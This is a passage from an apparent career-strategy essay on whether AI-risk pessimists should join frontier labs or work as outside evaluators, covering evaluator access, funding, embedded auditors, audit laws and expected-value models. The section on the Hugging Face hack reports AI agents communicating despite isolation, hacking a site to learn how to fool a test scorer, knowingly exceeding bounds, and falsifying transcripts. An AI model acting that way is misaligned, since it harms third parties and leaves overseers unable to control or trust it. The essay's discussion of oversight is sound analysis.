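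The language of pacing soon spread. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the labs to coordinate on pacing the frontier, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They may have borrowed the phrase from the employees, but they wrote about alarming behaviour by AI models, which could have prompted the letter on its own.

Employees would show more influence if they got a lab to give up something it wanted. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies tried this in another letter. They urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time for an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. A company turning down a contract it would otherwise have accepted would be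 better evidence that such a letter worked than the number of signatures.

### The compute OpenAI promised for superalignment

OpenAI's superalignment team studied how to align AI systems much more capable than people, and the company had publicly promised 20 percent of its compute to the work. In spring 2024 several senior members of the team left, citing a lack of support. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had reportedly not given the team access to the promised share. The company then dissolved the team.

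This counts against inside influence because the team started from a strong position, with senior people and a public promise that included a number. If they couldn't get what OpenAI had already promised, a new employee can hardly expect to win a costly concession by argument alone.

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without its safety staff. Insiders may have won the lab's public promise to the team in the first place, and the team may have received more compute than OpenAI would otherwise have spent on safety. The complaint also came from people who left, and colleagues who stayed may have seen the dispute differently. The case is reasonable evidence that such a promise can fail, but it doesn't show that the safety staff achieved nothing.

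The resignations also gave outsiders information about OpenAI's priorities that its announcements didn't, and 80,000 Hours now cites them as a reason for concern about the company. Only people who had joined the company could send that signal, though they gave up their say inside OpenAI by leaving. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, moved to Anthropic and later signed "Pacing the Frontier".

A few months earlier, in autumn 2023, OpenAI's board had fired Altman for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and he returned and replaced the board. Staff can evidently defeat a lab's board when enough of them want the same thing, but these employees wanted their chief executive back, and a worried minority can't make the same threat work by itself.

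### If the worried stay away

If a pessimistic researcher refuses a job on a lab's safety team, the lab will probably hire someone who worries less and who might be quicker to accept that a model is safe. If money for safety work outside the labs is scarce, she may also take a post or grant that another worried person would have used. The lab would then have one fewer cautious employee, with no gain outside to make up for it.

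80,000 Hours is sceptical of the related argument that taking a harmful job does no extra harm because somebody else would take it otherwise. A lab that offers someone a job presumably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that labs are short of talent. So when a pessimist declines, some of the work may go undone or be done less well, which is good if the job would mainly have advanced capabilities but bad if it would have made a model safer.

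One commenter found it hard to reconcile Elmore's low opinion of what safety-minded lab employees achieve with their high salaries. Another, Will Aldred, explained that these employees could be helping a company build lucrative products without making it more cautious or solving the hard parts of alignment. High pay is evidence that a lab values their work, but the reasons may be commercial.

Remmelt Ellen's complaint that safety teams make a lab look safer applies even to people whose advice the lab ignores, because recruits and politicians may see worried experts on the payroll and assume that the company listens to them. Carlsmith wrote his post partly to address this danger by explaining how limited his endorsement of Anthropic was, but many people who find his job there reassuring will never read it. Some researchers doubt that labs need pessimists to improve their image, since work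 on extinction strikes most people as odd and there are easier ways to win goodwill, but a respected pessimist on the staff is likely to impress the talented engineers who do take extinction seriously and whom the labs want to hire.

The balance between influence and respectability depends on who is joining. A well-known pessimist like Carlsmith lends a lab more respectability than an unknown engineer would, but he is also more likely to get a hearing. If the researcher with two offers is little known, she will probably add little to the lab's reputation and have little say in its decisions. Her best reason to join would then be research she couldn't do as well anywhere else. Parikh, despite his reasons to join a lab, wrote under Carlsmith's post that many people who could work at Anthropic could do something more altruistically ambitious.

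## The case for staying independent while gaining access

The researcher with two job offers could look for a third, from an outside evaluator with access to the labs' models. She might then test unreleased models without taking a lab's salary or equity. Beth Barnes made a similar move in the summer of 2022, when she left OpenAI after three years. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Barnes thought a neutral organisation should be developing tests for AI systems. She had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside.

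Barnes founded METR on her own that year as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and METR became a separate organisation in December 2023. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million, so an evaluator can now grow large without a lab's money. Whether it can stay independent depends on what it agrees to in exchange for access.

### What the lab controls

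An outside evaluation usually starts when a lab agrees to one, since few laws yet require it. The lab and the evaluator choose the questions to study, and the lab decides which models, records and staff the evaluator can access. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, runs its tests and drafts a report, which the lab checks for secrets.

The lab can exert pressure at each of these points. It can pick an evaluator it expects to be gentle, keep an awkward question out of scope, hand over a model just before release, or ask for cuts to the report. It may also have honest reasons for a cut. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters, in the report CNA carried, that evaluators may need the same information to assess a risk that companies guard as intellectual property. Readers of the finished report can't easily tell whether the lab had an honest reason for a cut or was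 pressuring the evaluator.

How much evaluators can conclude about a model depends on what they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, describes the main levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Outside-the-box access includes training data, code, documentation and the lab's own test results. Evaluators who have only a model's answers may be unable to tell whether the model is safe or has recognised that it is being tested, and training records could help them find out.

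Brundage, who left OpenAI partly to be less biased, founded an auditing institute called AVERI in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's founding framework, which holds that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information and defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of one system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking that should remain reliable even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Nearly all the evaluations described below are towards the lower end.

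Publication terms vary just as much, even for one evaluator. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each participating company a private report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. A few weeks later, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the model's raw written reasoning and a second version of the model without the usual safeguards, but its communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR (2026) disclosed this in a note at the top. An evaluator's reputation for independence is therefore a poor guide to how independent any particular report is.

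METR has criticised labs that give it access. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated AI research and said the analysis didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from such surveys. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any evaluator was publicly known to have had. One case can't show that labs never punish criticism, but it is evidence against the simplest fear, that one harsh review will end the relationship.

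### Who pays

METR takes no money from labs for any of its risk assessments, including its reviews of a company's own analysis. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It does accept free use of the labs' models, which can be worth a lot. In the Hugging Face investigation, three people used roughly $400,000 of OpenAI's credit in six days.

Apollo Research generally charges the companies it works for a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, turns down other grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. OpenAI has a similar rule. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised OpenAI's policy, assessors receive funding or subsidised computing, and the amount never depends on whether their results are favourable.

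One practical argument for Apollo's approach is that evaluators need "a viable business model", as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, put it in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A field funded by donations depends on the few people willing to give, and they may lose interest. But even when an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on its findings, its future income can still depend on the lab wanting to hire it again. METR avoids that problem but relies on philanthropists whose social world overlaps with the labs'. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it has hired from organisations close to its funders. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such ties in good faith, though the ties still create the appearance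 of a conflict.

A dispute over Epoch AI shows the risk of not disclosing ties to a lab. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems for testing AI. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that it should have been more open. He said that its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch had kept back a separate set and had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the rest.

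Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent, but the model version, computing budget and problems all differed from those in OpenAI's test. People who had thought FrontierMath was independent of OpenAI now had to rely on a verbal promise between Epoch and OpenAI. If Epoch had announced the funding from the start, readers could have decided how much to discount the scores, and the mathematicians could have chosen whether to take part. METR's note about OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol post did at least let readers decide how much to discount that post.

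### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigate at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work, for which they took no payment. They read messages the agents had left for one another and about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. A watchdog limited to public documents would not have had access to these records or interviews.

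Their findings changed the public account of the attack's size and motive. People had believed that one or two agents carried it out, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 took part, out of some 1,200 that had been communicating when they were supposed to be isolated. In July OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* recounts. The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They also found that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined in anyway.

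It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI would have disclosed on its own. OpenAI published a separate report on the same day, informed partly by the outsiders' work. Earlier in August, at the Black Hat security conference, it had also revealed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that their compromise of OpenAI's own systems had continued after 13 July. Both facts were serious, and both lay outside the investigators' remit.

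OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed to cover only seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for. The investigators didn't study how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. These omissions matter a great deal to a pessimist, who would want to know whether the company could prevent another attack. The three investigators were well-qualified outsiders, but they had agreed not to look into that.

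Wijk and colleagues also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. They couldn't search its systems directly or query the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by looking for signs of the intrusion, and later added a much larger set covering agents that used the message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript where each was written. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Because most of the transcripts had small gaps, they believed they had only a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity there. The check was clever, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so it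 couldn't reveal anything missing from both.

The agents themselves had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

An evaluator can refuse a lab's money and still depend on the lab's model to understand the evidence. Three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material because they couldn't get through it themselves in six days. Instances of the same model had made up about 5 percent of the agents they were investigating. The model made errors that they missed for some time, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could in principle have misled them on purpose.

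OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, other than a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators say they noted every cut that was important to their conclusions, such as some details of how the unreleased model was trained. They also accepted suggestions from OpenAI about emphasis and tone. Readers can't see the earlier drafts, so they can't judge whether these changes made the report clearer or just gentler. One investigator was free to write a blunter piece of her own, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the hack a major warning shot and perhaps the last.

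The investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice, which led them to substantially expand and revise their report. They reasonably praised its staff for this, but a less helpful company could have held them to the agreed two days and received a thinner report.

### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and give them the kind of access employees have. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Negotiations over the details were difficult, and Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

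Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closest to combining independence with access. It covers six METR employees, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Architecture is excluded because evaluators may also work with Anthropic's competitors. The six can't share what they learn even with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means few people at METR can check the team's judgment or notice if the team is becoming too sympathetic to Anthropic.

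Six people can't cover much of a frontier lab. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. He would rather have them there than not, but he thinks the public should treat the arrangement as a pilot.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Another evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the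 two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab they assess. METR and Accenture deserve different degrees of trust, even though Anthropic calls them by the same name.

OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in one large training run, which is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.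 Goodfire looks more like a contractor than a watchdog, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are more detailed. Six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This at least tells readers that something is missing, but they might never see a worried employee's warning.

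Employees may also be reluctant to talk. Balesni and Korbak believe that OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said publicly that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputes his account. Whoever is right, staff who believe him have a reason to be careful with evaluators. METR proposed in October that labs allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if staff trusted that the interviews were private.

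### Access by right

Every arrangement so far has depended on a lab's consent, and the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't change this because it is voluntary. CNBC quotes the accord as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Thezvi notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's more demanding pledge.

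Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, so nobody knows yet how well it will work.

Legally required audits protect independence because they limit how a lab can retaliate against a critical auditor. If access is voluntary, the lab can end the programme after a harsh report, and the auditor knows this while writing. If the law requires an audit, the lab can drop that auditor but must admit another. A law that specifies what an audit must cover also strengthens the auditor's position in disputes over scope. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't insist on studying OpenAI's safeguards, whereas an auditor with a statutory duty to examine them could refuse to sign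 off until she had.

SB 315 leaves part of the problem in place, because the developer commissions the audit. The developer can presumably choose among auditors, who may compete for the work by being accommodating. Experiments on auditors' pay suggest how far this might bias their findings. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register could hurt auditors who become known as lenient, but it wouldn't stop companies from choosing them.

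Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the government, so a bank can't choose them, negotiate what they may look at or ask them to leave. A pessimist who wants both access and independence might do best in a similar government job, though few exist in AI and governments can also pressure their own staff.

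Technology can remove some of a lab's control without any law. In a pilot with AVERI, an evaluator tested a Google model without Google being able to see the test prompts. A company that knows the prompts could prepare its model for them, or learn from them what worries a government. MINT Research suggests that this method could become one way to provide the access that new laws require. The method protects the evaluator's prompts, but the company still decides which model to supply.

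### Working inside, then leaving to speak

A pessimist could also work at a lab to learn how it operates, then leave to say what she thinks. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, made news around the world when he left Google in May 2023 after a decade there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how it affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly.

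Hinton's example doesn't offer much encouragement to an unknown researcher. Leaving Google made it easier for him to speak, but people listened because of his scientific reputation, which he had mostly earned before Google hired him. His warnings also didn't depend on Google's secrets.

Jacob Coxon is closer to her position. He quit Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Giving it up made it harder to dismiss him as someone promoting his employer's products. CNBC reports that Amodei called for a slower pace of development after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced similar fears. The timing suggests the departures may have influenced him. But the Hugging Face hack and the arguments over OpenAI's new model were also in the news that summer, and Amodei had already signed "Pacing the Frontier".

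The advantage of having worked inside a lab also fades. Barnes left OpenAI before it released ChatGPT, and whatever she knew about its unreleased models in 2022 would be of little use for understanding GPT-6 Astra. Labs replace models within months and rewrite policies nearly as often. A former employee's understanding of how a lab makes decisions probably lasts longer, because habits and personalities change more slowly than models, but it too becomes unreliable once the people she knew have left. METR's staff can renew their access with every engagement, while a former employee can't go back to check whether her criticism still applies.

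Her duty of confidentiality doesn't fade at the same rate. Someone who leaves a lab usually remains bound to protect its secrets, even if she signed nothing that bars criticism. She can announce that the company's safety testing is inadequate, but she may not be able to publish the test results that convinced her. Her audience then has to decide whether to believe her without seeing the evidence, and the lab can reply that she has misunderstood or is out of date. (Exit agreements can restrict her further, as Daniel Kokotajlo found at OpenAI.)

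Fear can keep former staff quiet as well. One former employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed OpenAI's research for unflattering implications. He would speak only anonymously because he feared retaliation in his career. AI safety is a small field, and a critic may need a reference or a grant from someone close to her old employer.

Someone who joins a lab planning to leave later faces pressure on her judgment from the first day, and any harm her work causes begins then too. She might put off leaving because the next model seems too important to miss, or because another year would bring more equity. A plan to join, learn and speak out is therefore safest for someone who sets a leaving date in advance and tells it to friends outside the lab. Barnes and Brundage used their freedom to build organisations that can seek new access.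 This keeps their knowledge from going stale, but they have to negotiate with the labs again.

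## How a high risk estimate changes the choice

A simple calculation suggests that a high risk estimate alone doesn't support either joining a frontier lab or staying outside. A pessimist who thinks AI will probably end in catastrophe might conclude that she should have nothing to do with the companies building it, while someone else with the same estimate might conclude that she should work close to the dangerous models.

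### Comparing the two jobs

Suppose the researcher with two job offers expects to do good mainly by finding a serious safety problem and getting somebody to deal with it. The value of each job is then a product of five numbers:

value = chance of finding a serious problem × chance of telling people who can act × chance that they act × share of the total risk this removes × total risk

The total risk is her own risk estimate. The other numbers are inventions and don't describe any real lab or watchdog.

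| | Watchdog | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a serious problem | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of telling people who can act | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that they act | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share of total risk this removes | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Product of the four | 0.00045 | 0.0003 |

At the watchdog she sees less and finds fewer problems, but little stops her from publishing them. Governments and labs usually ignore her. When they do respond, the result may be a rule that binds every lab, which removes more of the risk. At the lab she finds more problems and her managers are more likely to act, but half her warnings never reach senior managers, and a fix applies to only one company.

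At her estimate of 30 percent, the watchdog job lowers the chance of catastrophe by 135 in a million and the lab job lowers it by 90 in a million. If she thought the risk was 10 percent, the figures would be 45 and 30. At 80 percent, they would be 360 and 240. The watchdog job reduces the risk by one and a half times as much in every case, because both reductions are proportional to the total risk.

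*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a set of deliberately simple models from the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. In the simplest model, increasing the AI safety workforce from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by ten percentage points, so each extra career averts about 10 microdooms. Another model, with diminishing returns and different assumptions, gives 49. The invented jobs above are not absurd by comparison. These models measure benefit in percentage points of risk removed, so a fall from 70 percent to 60 is worth the same as a fall from 20 to 10. If the researcher counted this way, her risk estimate wouldn't affect the size of the benefit.

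Some pessimists measure progress in odds instead. A risk of 50 percent means odds of one to one, and a risk of 99 percent means odds of 99 to one. If a piece of good work lowers the odds of catastrophe by the same small percentage whatever the starting risk, it lowers the probability by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the risk estimate. That product is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.0099 at 99 percent, so the work looks about 25 times less valuable to somebody at 99 percent than to somebody at 50 percent. But the value of both jobs falls by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change.

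What a high estimate usually does is strengthen the case for working on AI at all, compared with a career in something else.

### What a lab could fix

The ranking depends on how much of the risk a fix inside the lab would remove. If it removed 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the lab job would be worth 0.0015 of the total risk, more than three times as much as the watchdog job. Given the other numbers, the jobs are equal at 1.5 percent, and she should prefer the lab if she expects a fix there to remove more, whether she puts the total risk at 10 percent or 80 percent.

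People with high estimates often expect labs to fix only a very small share of the risk. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to align a superintelligence will expect a catastrophe and little benefit from better testing at one company. Rogero, who thinks the labs' safety work misses the hard problems, would presumably put the share close to zero. But another person may estimate the risk at 80 percent because she thinks labs in a hurry will skip precautions they already know about, even though the technical problems are manageable. In that case, an employee who got one of those precautions adopted might remove a good deal of risk.

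It helps to separate the risk estimate from tractability, which is how far more good work would reduce the risk, and from trust in the labs. A pessimist might put the risk at 60 percent but think alignment is tractable. If she expects a fix inside the lab to remove 5 percent of the risk and accepts the table's other numbers, she would estimate that the lab job averts 900 microdooms and the watchdog job 270, so she would join the lab.

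An optimist might put the risk at 5 percent. He agrees with her that a fix would remove 5 percent of it, but he thinks lab managers would act on an employee's warning only one time in a hundred. For him, the lab job is worth 0.00015 of the total risk. The watchdog job is still worth 0.00045, because he expects governments to act on its findings. He therefore stays outside, even though his risk estimate is a twelfth of hers.

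People also combine these beliefs in unexpected ways. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* puts the chance that AI dooms humanity within 15 years at 2.76 percent, and supports work on AI safety anyway. Carlsmith shares much of Rogero's pessimism but took the job at Anthropic.

The researcher's risk estimate and her expectations of a lab job aren't fully independent. The estimate already includes a guess about how the labs will behave, so if she learned that they were more careful than she had thought, she would probably lower it and also expect more from a job there. Somebody who noticed only the lower estimate might think it had made the lab look better, when the new evidence about the labs had caused both changes.

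### Where the calculation breaks down

The size of the risk does sometimes affect the ranking. The calculation assumes that a fix removes the same share of the risk whatever the total, which is often wrong if several dangers could each cause a catastrophe on their own.

Suppose there are two such dangers, say a model that escapes control and a war fought with AI weapons, and that they are independent. If each has a 10 percent chance of happening, the total risk is 19 percent. Removing one leaves 10 percent, which cuts the total by nearly half. If each has an 80 percent chance, the total risk is 96 percent, and removing one leaves 80 percent, which cuts the total by only a sixth.

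A broader measure, such as an international slowdown, might instead halve both dangers. If each danger starts at 10 percent, halving both removes about as much risk as eliminating one. If each starts at 80 percent, halving both removes a third of the total risk, twice as much as eliminating one. A pessimist who believes in several separate dangers therefore has a reason to prefer broad measures to narrow ones. Whether this favours staying outside depends on the job, because outside work can be broad, like a watchdog's campaign for a treaty, or narrow, like an evaluator's tests of only whether models can help make bioweapons.

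The calculation also omits any harm the lab job does. Suppose the researcher's work prevents 0.0003 of catastrophes, as in the table, but also speeds up the lab, which turns 0.0002 of the good outcomes into catastrophes. If the risk is 10 percent, she prevents 30 microdooms and causes 180. If it is 80 percent, she prevents 240 and causes 40. In this example, a higher risk makes the job look better, because there are fewer good outcomes to lose. Few critics of the labs would expect that result. The watchdog job is still better in both cases, though, and most pessimists would assume the lab job does much more harm, since they think the world badly needs extra time.

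People disagree about how much harm to assume. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of views on taking jobs that advance AI capabilities, thought that effective altruists generally focus too much on how bad it is to speed up AI.

Outside jobs can do harm as well. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, which estimates the value of such careers under different beliefs, warned that the whole field can give decision-makers a false sense of safety. Researchers have reasons to speak well of their colleagues and possible employers, and to publish an impressive idea even if it draws attention to something dangerous. The commenter also quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has suggested that small catastrophes might provoke safeguards against large ones. If he is right, an insider who quietly fixes minor failures could remove the warnings that would have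 alarmed governments. (It would be a strange reason to leave a known fault in place, and Bostrom himself says that it isn't obvious which effect is larger.)

Personal fit can easily matter more than anything in the table. In one of the microdoom models, a tenth of the people in AI safety account for nine-tenths of the impact. The person at the middle of the distribution averts 31 microdooms and the person at the 90th percentile averts 269, nearly nine times as many, while the invented watchdog job is only one and a half times as good as the lab job. If the researcher would be excellent at experiments on large models and ordinary at writing reports for legislators, that difference could determine which job is better. The model's figures rest on assumptions about how talent is distributed, not measurements. Another commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* also thought that a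 few people would do most of the good, and added that applicants can make reasonable guesses about where they would fall, for example from their published research.

She should also ask how many people already do each job. The same discussion includes a suggestion that each doubling of effort might cut the risk by 5 to 10 percent of its current level. Suppose the lower figure holds separately for each group, and that a hundred people work as watchdogs and a thousand work on safety inside labs. One more watchdog would then remove about 0.07 percent of the risk, and one more insider about 0.007 percent. These head counts are also invented, but a pessimist would learn more about her choice from the real ones than from refining her risk estimate.

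Pessimists often expect the danger soon, and short timelines tend to reduce the value of outside work more than lab work. Outside pressure tends to work through journalists, courts and legislatures, which need time. The audits that Illinois now requires, for instance, don't start until 2028. A lab employee can sometimes get a fix into the next model within weeks. Suppose short timelines cut the chance that anyone acts on a watchdog's findings from 5 percent to 2 percent. The watchdog job would then be worth 0.00018 of the total risk, less than the lab job's 0.0003.

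But a new employee also needs time to earn her colleagues' trust before they listen to her, and the lab may show its most sensitive work only to senior staff. Governments can also move quickly after a shock. The White House accord came about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, though the accord was voluntary. A high risk estimate also doesn't imply a short timeline. Someone can think catastrophe is 80 percent likely and expect it in 2070, which leaves plenty of time to pass laws.

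### Who stays behind

The calculation so far leaves out other people's choices. Many people face a similar choice, and the most worried are probably the most likely to refuse or leave lab jobs.

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of departure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a company, school or government gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty can keep them there long enough to try voice. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first, although their complaints would have been the most effective. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. Its most demanding customers switched to lorries, so it lost its strongest critics, and it could manage without their fares because public money covered its losses. Similarly,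 a lab with eager investors and many applicants can manage without a worried researcher.

Hirschman also pointed out that people can't always escape a problem by leaving. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools. Similarly, quitting a lab doesn't make a researcher any safer from an AI catastrophe. In such cases, Hirschman thought the real choice was between voice from inside the organization and voice from outside it.

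In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) thought that a cult becomes more fanatical after a failed prophecy because its most sceptical members leave, even if no individual becomes more fanatical. He compared this to cooling a trapped gas by letting the fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. At a lab, the most worried people would be the ones leaving, so the group would become calmer.

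A safety team of ten might have risk estimates of 80, 60, 40, 20, 10, 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 percent, which average 25 percent. If the two most worried people leave, the average falls to just under 14 percent, although nobody has changed her mind. The middle estimate stays at 10 percent, so a simple vote on releasing a model might come out the same. The team's discussions would probably change more. The person at 40 percent, previously a moderate among the worried, would become the team's most extreme member, and her colleagues may find her easier to dismiss. Yudkowsky thought that one famous, articulate dissenter makes milder disagreement look reasonable, though he was writing about internet forums and admitted that the theory may not have served him well in practice.

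His evidence is anecdotal. In one case from *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, a small faction on a mailing list insulted the libertarians until most of them left, and the list then moved to the left. He doesn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after the departures. The idea has some support from elsewhere. A commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* says that the political theorist Russell Hardin had proposed the same mechanism earlier, in a book that explains apparently irrational behaviour as rational choice. But labs, unlike cults, hire constantly, and new recruits may bring new worries. OpenAI lost many safety-focused staff in 2024, yet hundreds of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later. Either most of the worried staff had stayed, or others had joined them or become worried since.

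A lab that loses its dissenters could also try setting up teams to attack its safety claims. Another of Yudkowsky's readers pointed to the American intelligence agencies' 2007 report on Iran's nuclear programme. The agencies had stopped pushing analysts towards unanimity and set up teams to attack the report's conclusions. But people who think a model is safe may not attack a lab's safety claims as hard as someone who fears the model.

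Outside watchdogs also lose allies when worried employees leave a lab. When a watchdog publishes a report, such an employee may read it, explain it to a manager and point out which objections are serious. Suppose these departures lower the chance that anyone acts on the watchdog's findings from 5 percent to 3. The value of the watchdog job then falls to 0.00027 of the total risk, slightly below that of the lab job. A later pessimist could therefore be wrong to follow the first few to the watchdog, even if they could have been right to go and she shared all their beliefs about AI. It would make sense for her to find out where other pessimists are working before deciding where she is most useful.

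Keeping all the worried people inside would also have a drawback, because a lab can ignore complaints from staff who will never leave. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and therefore easy to discount. He thought complaints work better when the people making them might credibly leave, as long as leaving isn't so easy that they never bother to complain.

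Outside critics can hurt a lab in ways that an employee usually can't. They can embarrass it in public, as Habryka did over Anthropic's concealed agreements, help legislators write a stricter law, or persuade good engineers to work somewhere else. The possibility of exposure can also help insiders. A manager may ignore an employee who says a policy is wrong, but if the employee can add that a watchdog will probably notice it, she gives the manager a second reason to listen.

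A pessimist who turns down a job at a lab has less leverage over it than one who resigns. Coxon's warning would probably have drawn little attention if he had never worked at Anthropic. A lab won't notice that an unknown researcher never applied, so any pressure she puts on it from outside has to come from her work.

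## Whether independence makes assessments more accurate and better believed

An unknown outsider can't rely on her position to influence a lab, so her assessments have to be accurate and believed. Independence might help with accuracy but do little for credibility, or the reverse. No experiment seems to have compared dependent and independent evaluators of AI, but economists and medical researchers have studied similar conflicts of interest in factories, drug trials and bond markets.

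### Pollution audits in Gujarat

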